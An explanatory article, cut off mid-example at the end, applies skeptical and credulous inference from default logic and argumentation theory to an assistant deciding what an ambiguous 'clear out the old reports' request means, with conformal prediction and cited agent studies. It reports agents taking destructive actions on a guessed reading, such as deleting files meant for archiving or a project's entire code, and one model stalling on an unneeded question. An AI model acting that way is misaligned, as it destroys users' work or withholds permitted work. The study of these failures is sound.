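# Skeptical and credulous inference of what a user intends

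## An ambiguous request and two rules for acting on it

Skeptical and credulous inference are two ways of reasoning from information that supports several incompatible explanations. A skeptical reasoner accepts a conclusion only if it holds under every one of these explanations, while a credulous reasoner accepts it if it holds under at least one. Logicians drew the distinction in the 1980s while studying conflicting rules of thumb. An AI assistant faces a choice between the two whenever a user's request could mean more than one thing. The choice matters in practice because assistants built on large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) now delete files, send email and move money for their users.

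Suppose a folder holds 120 reports: 40 superseded drafts, 50 final reports more than a year old and 30 recent final reports. The user writes only "clear out the old reports". The assistant sees three possible meanings and judges some more likely than others.

| Files | Reading A (probability 0.6) | Reading B (0.3) | Reading C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 superseded drafts | delete | delete | move to an archive |
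| 50 old final reports | leave in the folder | delete | move to an archive |
| 30 recent final reports | leave in the folder | leave in the folder | leave in the folder |

Under all three readings, the drafts leave the folder and the recent final reports stay. There is a 0.9 probability that the user wants the drafts deleted, but under reading C they go to an archive, so deletion is not common to all three. Something different happens to the old final reports under each reading.

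The skeptical rule is to accept and act on only what holds under every reading that the assistant takes seriously. Here the assistant may take the 40 drafts out of the folder. It may not delete any files, since reading C involves no deletion, or touch the old finals, since reading A leaves them where they are. The rule doesn't settle where the drafts should go, but if the assistant moves them somewhere retrievable, it has done the part common to all three readings and can still do the rest later.

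The credulous rule is to accept and act on whatever holds under at least one such reading. Reading B alone is therefore enough to permit deleting 90 files, three quarters of the folder, although the probability that the user meant B is 0.3. If the user meant A, the assistant wrongly deletes 50 final reports, and if the user meant C, all 90 deletions are wrong. The rule ignores how probable each reading is, so it equally permits deleting only the 40 drafts, or archiving 90 files and deleting none. The assistant can carry out only one of these plans, and the rule gives it no way to choose.

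### From a message to a set of readings

A reading is one candidate explanation of what the user wants, complete enough to determine what should be done. "The user would like a tidier folder" explains the message but is not a reading, because it doesn't determine what should happen to any particular file. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses much the same idea, in which each plausible interpretation of a request corresponds to its own sequence of actions. The paper calls a request underspecified when its words and context together do not fix one sequence, and treats ambiguity as a property of the language alone. Context can therefore settle an ambiguous request. "Clear out the old reports" would need hardly any interpretation if the folder held nothing but drafts and the office had a written policy of deleting them.

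A request can also be unclear in several ways. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that carry out computer tasks, separates unclear goals, unclear context and unclear constraints, and within each it distinguishes ambiguous information from missing information. The folder request is unclear in all three ways. "Clear out" is ambiguous about the goal, "old" is ambiguous about which files the user means, and the user doesn't say whether the assistant may delete anything permanently.

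A more careful user would have written a longer message, but that helps only up to a point. Jones, Zhang and colleagues point out in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, rule and expectation. Nobody can do that, and trying would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language. They call an instruction an "imperfect proxy" for what the user intends. In one of their examples, a user wants a login account with limited privileges, but a small ambiguity in the wording misleads the agent into enabling password logins for the whole machine.

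The step from the message to the readings is abduction, which is inference from an observation to hypotheses that would explain it. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, report that it is commonly described as "deduction in reverse". Given the rule that A follows from B, and having observed A, one infers that B may hold. This conclusion is tentative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of someone who sees wet streets and infers that it has rained, but withdraws the inference after remembering that today is street-cleaning day and noticing that the roofs are dry. The user's message corresponds to the wet streets, and the readings correspond to the possible causes.

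Several explanations can fit one observation, and Kakas and Michael note that further requirements often narrow them down, such as requiring an explanation to assume no more than it needs. An assistant likewise has to drop implausible readings of a request, such as taking "clear out" to mean that someone should print the reports and carry them out of the building. Both rules apply only to the readings it still takes seriously, called the plausible set, which contains A, B and C in the example.

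Logicians who study abduction already use the same two rules. *Contextual Abductive Reasoning with Side-Effects* (2014) defines a conclusion as following credulously from an observation if at least one acceptable explanation of the observation leads to it, and skeptically if every acceptable explanation does. Under the skeptical rule, any other conclusion stays unknown. In the folder example, the message is the observation and its possible readings are the explanations.

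### Where the words come from

The terms date from *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987), which compared systems that reason with defaults, or rules that normally hold but have exceptions. Its running example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. A credulous reasoner tries to conclude as much as possible, and avoids contradicting itself by building two separate sets of conclusions, called extensions. The first contains the conclusion that Nixon was a pacifist, and the second contains the opposite conclusion.

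Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, credits the 1987 paper with bringing the words "skeptical" and "credulous" into this context, but says the distinction is older. It was implicit in Raymond Reiter's original work on default logic, and Drew McDermott had already written of "brave" and "cautious" reasoning. According to a 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic*, many of the early systems were credulous, and skepticism only gradually came to be seen as a workable alternative.

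"Skeptical" and "credulous" describe how an assistant handles competing interpretations of a request, not whether it trusts the user's honesty. Touretzky and his co-authors explain in a footnote that they had in mind the first philosophical skeptics, who refused to draw a conclusion whenever anyone could produce a reason for the opposite one. A skeptical assistant can assume that the person who wrote "clear out the old reports" is sincere and entitled to clear them out, but still be unsure which files the person means and what should happen to them. A credulous assistant may be very hard to fool with a lie and still act on the first interpretation that fits.

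The logicians also intended the two styles for different purposes. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes credulous conclusions as those a rational reasoner may hold and skeptical ones as those a rational reasoner must hold. Skeptical reasoning finds the uncontested conclusions, for instance so that an agent can add them to its beliefs. Credulous reasoning gives an overview of the possible conclusions so that the reasoner can choose among them on other grounds, such as preferences and values, and the entry recommends it especially where the choice settles a course of action. On that account, credulous reasoning is the first half of a decision, and an assistant that deletes 90 files because reading B is possible has skipped the second half, which is choosing between the readings.

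Horty grants that picking one coherent point of view and going along with it is a sensible and very common policy. But he objects that if the choice is arbitrary, two reasoners with the same information can reach different conclusions, and so can one reasoner on two different days. Given the same folder and the same message, one credulous assistant could leave 80 reports in the folder and another could leave 30.

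### Doing too little and doing the wrong thing

When an assistant following the skeptical rule errs, it does too little. If the user meant reading B, the 50 old finals are still in the folder, the drafts are in a holding area when they should be gone, and the user has to finish the job. An assistant following the credulous rule errs by doing the wrong thing, which the user may have to undo, if that is possible.

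Researchers who study today's agents mostly worry about the credulous error. She et al. call it "interpretation-level misalignment", meaning that the agent settles on one interpretation of an underspecified request and acts without checking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets. "Handle" could equally have meant rejecting the requests or just telling the user about them.

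*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task similar to the folder request, in which the verb "clear" could mean archive, delete, publish or resolve. It was one of five cases with an unclear verb or contradictory wording, and no model pointed out the problem to the user in any of them. Some of the outcomes were still harmless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, asked to "finalize" something, saved it and did not send it. Liu and colleagues call this "safety-by-luck", and they call the wider tendency to act on one interpretation without raising the doubt "action bias". They offer both as hypotheses drawn from 25 cases, which provide little evidence of how often any of this happens.

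Saying that these models followed the credulous rule would be a stretch, because an assistant can follow either rule only if it notices more than one reading, and an agent that never mentions an alternative may never have considered one. Touretzky and his co-authors made the same complaint about some early programs, which arbitrarily chose one answer about Nixon because they could not detect the conflict. The models also did not always err in the same direction. In another case, Opus 4.7 cleared a usage history without settling what "clear" meant. In a different task, where the user had supplied everything necessary, the same model delayed the work to ask for an account number it did not need.

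Which of the two errors is worse depends on three choices that the rules do not specify: which readings count, whether the assistant can ask the user, and how serious a mistake is allowed to be.

What each rule permits depends on which readings the assistant considers. If its designer decides that a probability of 0.1 is too low to consider, reading C drops out, and the skeptical rule now permits deleting the 40 drafts. If B drops out too, both rules permit deleting the drafts and nothing else. Suppose instead that the assistant thinks of a fourth reading, in which the user wants to keep the drafts as a record of edits and remove only the old finals. Not every reading then involves deleting the drafts, so the skeptical rule permits no change to the folder. Adding a reading never expands what the skeptical rule permits and never narrows what the credulous rule permits. A skeptical assistant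 can therefore be reckless if it overlooks plausible readings, and it will hardly ever act if it also considers far-fetched ones.

Holding back delays the work less when the agent can ask the user what they meant. Huang and colleagues list what an agent can do about a gap in its instructions: look for the missing information, ask, or proceed on an interpretation that may be wrong. If the user is at the keyboard, a question such as "Delete them or archive them, and do you mean the final reports as well?" can narrow the plausible readings to one, with a delay of perhaps a minute. If the assistant runs overnight and nobody will answer before morning, the same caution leaves the job undone for hours. Questions also wear people out. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that users who face frequent approval prompts often end up approving everything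 blindly or turning the prompts off.

The same team collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. The most common failure on the model's side, a factor in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user intended. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive, carrying out reading B when the user meant reading C. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Among the incidents where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40 percent involved losses that could not be fully recovered, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to fix. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they restored from the recycle bin, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of everyday mistakes.

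The spread in those figures matters more to the choice of rule than the 40 percent does. The same misreading of "clear out" can lose the user a few seconds or years of work, depending on whether a backup exists, and whoever sets up the system has some control over that. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them. In a folder on that filesystem, an assistant could act on reading B and stage the deletion of all 90 files. A user who had meant reading A would lose only the time it takes to look at the list and reject it.

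## Listing the things the user might mean

Being able to undo a mistake limits the harm from a wrong reading, but the assistant still has to think of the right one. Neither the skeptical nor the credulous rule helps with that, since both take the set of plausible readings as given.

### What counts as an explanation

Logicians have a precise test for whether something belongs on the list. As Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, set it out, abduction starts from a background theory T, an observation O and a stock of permitted hypotheses, called abducibles. A set H of permitted hypotheses explains O if it meets two conditions:

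- T and H together entail O, written T ∪ H ⊨ O.
- T and H together are consistent, so they do not contradict each other.

In the folder example, O is the fact that the user wrote "clear out the old reports". T contains what the assistant knows about the user and the office, including rules such as "someone who wants superseded drafts deleted will write a message like this". Together with T, the hypothesis that the user wants the drafts deleted entails the message. Suppose T also says that the firm must keep final reports for seven years and that this user always complies. Reading B, which deletes final reports after one year, then contradicts T, so the assistant can reject it without estimating its probability. But many real users who want drafts deleted would word the message differently, so practical systems tend to estimate how likely the message is under each hypothesis.

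The list can include only hypotheses that the system is permitted to consider. In s(CASP), the logic-programming system that Tudor and colleagues describe, a programmer declares each abducible (a hypothesis the system may assume) in advance, and the system considers both the case where it holds and the case where it doesn't. A wish that nobody declared cannot appear in any explanation, even if a colleague of the user would have guessed it immediately.

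Many definitions add a third condition, minimality, which requires that no smaller part of H explain O by itself. Without it, "the user wants the drafts deleted and the recent final reports deleted" would count as an explanation, because its first half already entails the message. The credulous rule could then permit deleting almost anything. This padded hypothesis would also weaken the skeptical rule, because it overrides the assistant's default assumption that users want unmentioned files left alone, which is the only reason the 30 recent reports stay in the folder.

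Minimality can also remove a reading that ought to stay. Suppose a designer writes reading A as {delete the drafts} and reading B as {delete the drafts, delete the old finals}. A alone explains the message, so B is not minimal and is removed, even though its probability is 0.3. If the designer instead writes A as "by 'old' the user means superseded" and B as "by 'old' the user means superseded or more than a year old", neither hypothesis is part of the other, and both stay. What happens to 50 files can therefore depend on how the designer phrased the hypotheses.

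### Where the readings come from

The simplest source of candidate plans is a fixed library, such as the one Henry Kautz used for plan recognition in the 1980s. The designer writes down the plans a user might be pursuing and the steps in each, and the assistant keeps every plan that fits what it has observed. An office assistant's library might contain year-end archiving, freeing disk space and preparing for an audit. Because the library is finite, the assistant can check every plan in it, so "every reading agrees" has a definite meaning. But if a user is clearing the folder to hand it over to a successor, a plan the library doesn't contain, the assistant will still interpret the request as one of the three it does.

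The list of possible meanings can also come from an explicit model of one particular user. *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for programs that help people keep up habits like exercise. The model consists of known facts, defaults and an order of priority among the defaults. Each default lets the program infer a consequent if the default's prerequisite holds and nothing contradicts its justification.

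In their recurring example, the agent knows that the user's blood pressure is high, and one default is that high blood pressure calls for a higher-intensity workout. Running and weight training qualify, while walking and yoga count as low intensity. The agent may recommend only one workout a day, so the defaults conflict and yield four extensions, one for each activity. The priorities rank the higher-intensity goal first and running above weight training, which leaves one extension, so the agent recommends a run.

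The user objects that their usual running route is under construction. The user and the agent repair the model by adding "no running" to the agent's knowledge of the world. The running extension now contradicts a known fact, so the agent recommends weights. They could also have deleted the default that makes running an option, with the same result, but Wolff and colleagues point out that the two repairs mean different things. The added fact records an obstacle. Once the roadworks end, someone can remove that fact, and the agent can recommend running again because the user's preference for it is still there. Deleting the default records that the user no longer considers running at all.

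The user's correction also needs interpreting. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a user who says "I don't want to go running because it is raining". The agent may have failed to detect the rain, the user may prefer not to run in the rain, or the user may never want to run in the rain. The researchers designed a dialogue to find out which. The agent states the goal, action and context behind its advice, the user picks out the part that is wrong, and the agent traces the error to a stored fact, a missing rule or a mistaken priority. The researchers had not yet tried the dialogue on users, and the 2024 framework assumes that user and agent can find the exact cause together.

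Priorities don't always leave a single extension. Wolff and colleagues, in *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents* (2024), describe a scheduling agent whose model of the user allows three plans for the day:

- jog in the morning and read in the afternoon
- go to the gym in the morning and jog in the afternoon
- read in the morning and jog in the afternoon

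All three include jogging, so the skeptical rule supports jogging today but no particular time for it. Then the user asks whether jogging can be avoided. The agent keeps the three plans and adds a fourth, the gym in the morning and reading in the afternoon. Not every plan includes jogging anymore, so the skeptical rule now supports only some form of exercise. The paper leaves open how the agent should choose among the plans.

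### Readings from a language model

Libraries and user models contain only what someone has put into them, whereas a language model can suggest readings of a request that nobody foresaw. The easiest way to collect these readings is to run the model several times and compare its answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, found that this works badly for ambiguous database questions with two or three correct readings each. In "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Ten independent samples from a small 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never produced all the correct readings of any question. The samples kept returning to the same interpretation. Ten matching samples are therefore poor evidence that a request is clear, because the model may favor one reading.

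Asking a model outright to list the readings works somewhat better. In a later revision of the paper, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, found every reading for 16 percent of the ambiguous questions at its high reasoning setting, while the small model managed 3.8 percent. Saparina and Lapata then trained the small model, rewarding it for covering all the valid answers when a question was ambiguous and for avoiding extra ones when it was clear. This raised its figure to 74.1 percent, though the trained model had the advantage of having practiced on questions from the same collection. On a different set of database questions, it found every reading 49.1 percent of the time, up from 9.3 percent before training. That is still a large gain, and it suggests that ordinary training had done little to teach the skill of listing readings.

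The weakness matters for methods that use samples to estimate how sure an assistant should be. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives a model several of its own sampled answers as a "belief state" before the model chooses whether to answer, ask or decline. The ambiguous questions in its test set have three meanings on average. If the samples all assume the same meaning, they will agree even though the model should be unsure.

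Larger sets of possibilities are harder to list in full. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models scientific puzzles for which a program could list every valid hypothesis. As the number of valid hypotheses grew, the models could still propose valid ones, but they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It tested eight language models on 27 datasets that call for explanations, from everyday stories to medical diagnosis. Models were much better at recognizing a good explanation than at proposing one. On ART, a dataset of short everyday stories, the average score was 84.5 percent when models chose from a list and 38.2 percent when they wrote the explanation themselves. On e-CARE, which covers cause and effect, the scores were 82.8 and 47.5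 percent. Some of the gap could come from the grading, because another language model compared the written explanations with a reference answer and may have marked down sensible ones that differed from it. Models also scored 10.6 points lower on average when a question could have several correct answers, which is closer to the task of listing what a user might mean.

Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models revise their answers as they receive more evidence. They gave each model evidence about a cyberattack in four to six installments and asked after each one who was responsible. In 78.5 percent of 400 runs, the model named the same attacker every time. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one. An assistant with this habit would settle on an interpretation of what the user wants after their first sentence and keep it for the rest of the conversation.

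None of these tasks involved working out what a user wanted, and the models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, were not the strongest available by then. Still, the gap between choosing and proposing suggests that a designer could draw candidates from several sources, such as the user's past requests, a plan library and a model prompted to list alternatives, and then have the model choose among them.

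### Deciding which readings to keep

Some candidates will be too unlikely to take seriously, so the assistant needs a cut-off. A designer could drop every reading below a probability of 0.2, say, but a model's probabilities are often wrong, and nobody would know how often that cut-off discards the right reading. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases. The designer chooses a tolerable error rate, ε, and the method produces sets that contain the right reading with probability at least 1 − ε. It works like this:

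1. Collect past requests for which the right reading is known. Suppose there are nine.
2. Look up the probability the model gave to the right reading each time. Suppose these were 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.08.
3. Subtract each from 1 to get an error score: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.92.
4. With N past cases, multiply N + 1 by 1 − ε, round up, and take the score at that rank, counting from the smallest. For ε = 0.2 the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.75.
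5. For a new request, keep every reading whose error score is no higher than that. Here, a reading needs a probability of at least 0.25.
6. If one reading remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the user.

The folder request has three readings, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At an error rate of ε = 0.2, the assistant keeps A and B, drops C, and asks the user which one they meant. A different error rate can give a different set of readings, which can change what the skeptical and credulous rules permit.

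| Tolerated error ε | Lowest probability kept | Plausible set | Act on one reading, otherwise ask | Skeptical rule permits | Credulous rule permits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | A | delete 40 drafts | delete 40 drafts | delete 40 drafts |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | A, B | ask | delete 40 drafts | delete 90 files |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | A, B, C | ask | move 40 drafts out of the folder | delete or archive 90 files |

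Asking whenever two readings remain is more cautious than the skeptical rule requires. At ε = 0.2, A and B both include deleting the drafts, so a skeptical assistant could delete those while it waits for an answer about the old finals.

The guarantee assumes that the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones. The error score of its right reading is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. However, a poor model gives right readings low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off and makes the sets bigger, so the user has to answer more questions.

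The guarantee requires enough past cases. With only nine, ε cannot go below 0.1, because a smaller ε would require a tenth score. The guarantee also requires new requests to resemble the old ones, so it doesn't cover an assistant that was calibrated on filing requests and is then asked to pay invoices.

### Robots that ask, and their successors

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If someone tells their system, KnowNo, to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The conformal calculation, calibrated on 400 examples, uses the probabilities of the five letters to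 narrow the options. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise a person chooses.

In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person, knowing only some of that person's preferences. It succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, against a target of 75 percent, while a version that never asked for help succeeded in 38 percent. The arm asked for help in 58 percent of steps and 92 percent of trials. In a kitchen, with a target of 85 percent, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time, completed 76 percent of tasks and asked for help in 67 percent. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly. It covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out, so completed tasks could fall short of the target.

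KnowNo worked as promised, but it asked for help so often that someone had to stay near the robot. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM 2, with the weaker GPT-3.5 in a test without the physical robot, the kitchen system still met its target, but the share of tasks in which it asked for help rose to 86 percent.

KnowNo and two related conformal methods did badly on a harder test, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail. For example, one version says to pour the coffee into a ceramic mug and the other just says "a mug", when both a ceramic and a glass mug are available. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, the sets were about the same size whether or not the task was ambiguous, and most systems either almost never asked or almost always did. A much simpler method, which has the model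 give one answer and label it "certain" or "uncertain", usually captured the user's intent more often. Ivanova and colleagues also repeated the original KnowNo experiment with GPT-3.5 and got results similar to the published ones, so they suspect that its tasks were too easy. All four models are now old, and stronger ones might do better.

This is compatible with the conformal guarantee, which concerns only how often the set contains the right option. A system could meet the guarantee by producing large sets for every request, clear or not, but the assistant couldn't use those sets to decide when to ask.

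In later work, *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) calibrates a judgement of whether an instruction is ambiguous, without listing its possible readings. Several language-model evaluators score how ambiguous the instruction is, and the conformal step classifies it as ambiguous, not ambiguous or uncertain. If the result is ambiguous or uncertain, the system can ask the surgeon a question. The calibration set has only 40 instructions, which is few for use in an operating room.

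*Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) applies the method to image search, where a user supplies a picture and describes a change to it. The system commits if the set of candidate images is small and asks a question if it is large. It also calibrates each type of query separately, because a single cut-off gives uneven coverage. An office assistant would need the same precaution, because its sets could contain the right reading for 90 percent of requests overall, but for 99 percent of formatting requests and only 60 percent of deletions.

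### When the set is too small or too large

If the list leaves out what the user meant, agreement among the other readings doesn't show what the user wants. Dropping reading C, for example, left only readings that agreed on deleting the 40 drafts.

Conformal prediction limits the risk that the listed readings agree on a wrong action, but less than it seems to. If every reading in the set supports the same action, that action is right whenever the set contains the true reading. At ε = 0.1, the assistant will therefore take a unanimous but wrong action on at most 10 percent of all requests. But if the readings agree on an action for only 20 percent of requests, all the sets that omit the true reading could fall within that 20 percent, and up to half of the unanimous actions could be wrong. A designer who plans to act on agreement should measure how often the agreed actions are right, as well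 as how often the sets contain the true reading.

An assistant that leaves possible readings off its list tends to treat almost every request as clear. Its samples match, it rarely asks questions, and its reading stays the same when the user adds information. When it does ask, users often reply that none of the options is what they meant. KnowNo's fifth option lets the model signal a missing reading before it acts, but only if the model detects that its list may be incomplete. Another sign is that users keep undoing actions that every listed reading supported, but this appears only after they have had to reverse the assistant's mistakes.

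Far-fetched readings cause the opposite problem by making the system too cautious. If each extra reading has an independent 10 percent chance of ruling out an action, the action has only a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 of them. Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that added options until their combined probability passed a fixed level. At the same nominal error rate, the simpler method was overcautious and asked for help in 87 percent of steps. Saparina and Lapata's trained model has a milder version of the problem. On conversational questions with a single meaning, only about 41 percent of the answers it offered were correct.

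Reducing one problem usually worsens the other, but not always by the same amount. Saparina and Lapata adjusted their model's training data to include three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they removed that adjustment, the share of correct answers on clear database questions rose from 74.7 to 81.7 percent, but the share of ambiguous questions for which the model found every reading fell from 74.1 to 9.2 percent. In an assistant that can delete files, that gain would be far too small to justify the loss.

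Paired tasks like those in AmbiK are an easy way to tell which problem an assistant has. The assistant receives a vague request, then the same request with the missing detail filled in. It should list several readings for the first and only one for the second. If it lists one both times, it is overlooking readings, and if it lists several both times, it is keeping too many.

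## The two rules defined in default logic and argumentation theory

After listing the plausible readings, the assistant has to work out what holds under all of them and what holds under only some. With three readings and three groups of files, it can compare the columns of a table. Requests with dozens of unclear details need a general procedure, and logicians have developed two. Default logic derives conclusions from conflicting rules of thumb, and argumentation theory determines which arguments can be accepted together when some attack others.

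### The folder as a default theory

Raymond Reiter introduced default logic in 1980. He wrote a default in the form α : β / γ, meaning that the consequent γ follows if the prerequisite α holds and nothing contradicts the justification β. A default theory ⟨W, D⟩ combines a set W of certain facts with a set D of defaults.

To build an extension, the assistant starts with W and applies defaults one at a time, adding each consequent, until no more defaults apply. It then checks that the result does not contradict the justification of any default it used. If the result passes, the extension consists of that result and everything that logically follows from it. Applying the defaults in a different order can produce a different extension.

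In the folder example, W contains m, the fact that the user wrote "clear out the old reports", and these strict rules:

- The user means at most one of A, B and C.
- Under A, the drafts go in the trash for good and the old finals stay.
- Under B, the drafts and the old finals both go in the trash for good.
- Under C, the drafts and the old finals both go to an archive.
- A file that goes to the trash or the archive leaves the folder, and no file goes to both.

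D contains four defaults:

- m : A / A
- m : B / B
- m : C / C
- ⊤ : the recent finals stay / the recent finals stay

The symbol ⊤ means that the last default has no prerequisite. It expresses the assumption that users want unmentioned files left alone.

Suppose the assistant applies the default for A first. Its prerequisite, m, is in W, and nothing in W contradicts A, so the assistant adds A. W allows only one reading, so adding A rules out B and C and blocks their defaults. The fourth default still applies. The result is an extension, E_A, in which the drafts go and all the final reports stay. Starting with B or C instead gives E_B or E_C. There is no fourth extension, because a set containing two readings would contradict W, and a set containing none would leave a default the assistant could still apply.

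The skeptical conclusions are those in all three extensions. They include that the drafts leave the folder, that the recent finals stay, and that the user means A, B or C. W doesn't entail the last of these, only that the user means at most one of the three. But every extension contains one of them, so every extension entails that the list is complete.

The credulous conclusions include deleting the drafts, archiving the drafts, keeping the old finals and removing the old finals. Horty points out that such a set is strange. It contains "the old finals stay" and "the old finals are removed", but not their conjunction, because no single extension contains both. Ordinary logical inference from the set would therefore produce a contradiction. One repair is to weaken each entry to a statement such as "there is good reason to believe that the old finals stay". This makes the set consistent, but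 Horty observes that it no longer answers the original question of what to conclude.

### Arguments that attack one another

Phan Minh Dung proposed a more abstract approach in 1995. His argumentation frameworks ignore what each argument says and record only which arguments attack which. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, collect the standard definitions, of which these matter here:

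- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains.
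- A stable extension is a complete extension that attacks every argument outside it.

Let A now stand for the argument "the user means reading A, so do what that reading requires", and likewise for B and C. Only one can be right, so each attacks the other two, which makes six attacks.

To find the grounded extension, the assistant starts with the empty set, adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats this until nothing changes. The empty set can defend only arguments that have no attackers. A, B and C each have two attackers, so the first step adds nothing and the grounded extension is empty.

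The preferred extensions are larger. A attacks B and C, its only attackers, so the set {A} defends A and is admissible. Adding B or C would create a conflict, so {A} is a preferred extension, as are {B} and {C}. All three are also stable, since each attacks both arguments outside it. Each reading is in one preferred extension but none is in all three, so a credulous assistant may accept any reading and a skeptical one accepts none. A fourth argument, that the recent finals stay because the message doesn't mention them, would have no attackers, so it would belong to all three preferred extensions and to the grounded extension.

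Borg and Bex give an example with six arguments and four preferred extensions. Each argument belongs to at least one extension but none belongs to all four, so the credulous rule accepts every argument and the skeptical rule accepts none.

Some frameworks have no stable extension. Suppose a designer compares the readings in pairs and prefers A to B because A deletes fewer files, B to C because "clear out" sounds like deletion, and C to A because "old" should cover the old finals. Each argument now attacks one other, in a circle. The only complete extension is the empty set, which attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension. A program that checks whether every stable extension permits deleting the whole folder will then return yes, because there is no counterexample. Borg and Bex avoid this by defining skeptical acceptance only for frameworks that have at least one extension of the chosen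 kind.

### Degrees of skepticism

The grounded extension and the set of arguments common to all preferred extensions are both skeptical, but the grounded extension is stricter. The ideal extension lies between them and is the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains.

Two more arguments show the difference. U is "someone is still using the drafts, because somebody opened one yesterday", and N is "moving the drafts will interrupt nobody". U attacks N. Each of the three readings attacks U, since a user who wants the drafts gone has presumably finished with them. The designer trusts the request more than a guess based on a file log, so U does not attack the readings.

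The preferred extensions are now {A, N}, {B, N} and {C, N}. N is in all of them, but a different reading defends it from U in each one. N cannot defend itself, so {N} is not admissible and the ideal extension is empty. N needs better evidence to satisfy the stricter tests.

| What attacks U | Grounded extension | Ideal extension | In every preferred extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| only A, B and C, which also attack one another | empty | empty | N |
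| N as well, because this team never edits drafts | empty | N | N |
| also L, an unopposed log entry showing that a backup program opened the file | L, N | L, N | L, N |

In the second row, N can defend itself against U, which is enough for the ideal extension. The grounded extension requires a defense that ultimately rests on an unattacked argument, such as the log entry in the third row. An assistant could reasonably use the strictest test before an action it can't undo and the loosest before moving files to a holding area.

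*Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) notes that credulous and skeptical acceptance coincide under grounded semantics, because a framework has only one grounded extension. The same is true of the ideal extension. A designer who chooses grounded or ideal semantics has therefore already decided how skeptical the assistant will be.

### Two different questions about explanations

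When an assistant looks for explanations of a request, "Does this hold in every case?" can mean two things. One is whether a hypothesis appears in every explanation. The other is whether the request follows from a single explanation in every extension or only in some.

Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob supplied the vocabulary for comparing explanations in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction* (1995). A hypothesis is relevant if it belongs to at least one explanation and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Suppose a designer splits each reading of the folder request into a meaning for "old" and a meaning for "clear out":

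- A: "old" means superseded, and "clear out" means delete.
- B: "old" means superseded or more than a year old, and "clear out" means delete.
- C: "old" means superseded or more than a year old, and "clear out" means archive.

All four hypotheses are relevant and none is necessary. Yet every explanation implies that the drafts leave the folder, and an assistant that acted only on necessary hypotheses would miss this. If the assistant drops C as too improbable, "clear out means delete" becomes necessary.

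The other question arises because an explanation may still allow more than one conclusion. *Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (Booth, Gabbay and colleagues, 2014) treats an explanation as a change to an argumentation framework. The change explains skeptical support for an observation if every complete extension of the new framework contains an argument for the observation, and credulous support if at least one does.

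Their example is a short logic program written in bare letters. An office version with the same structure has three rules and one fact:

1. If a clean-up program is due to run and is not broken, it will clear the folder.
2. If the user does not ask the assistant, and the program is not broken, a colleague will start the program by hand and it will clear the folder.
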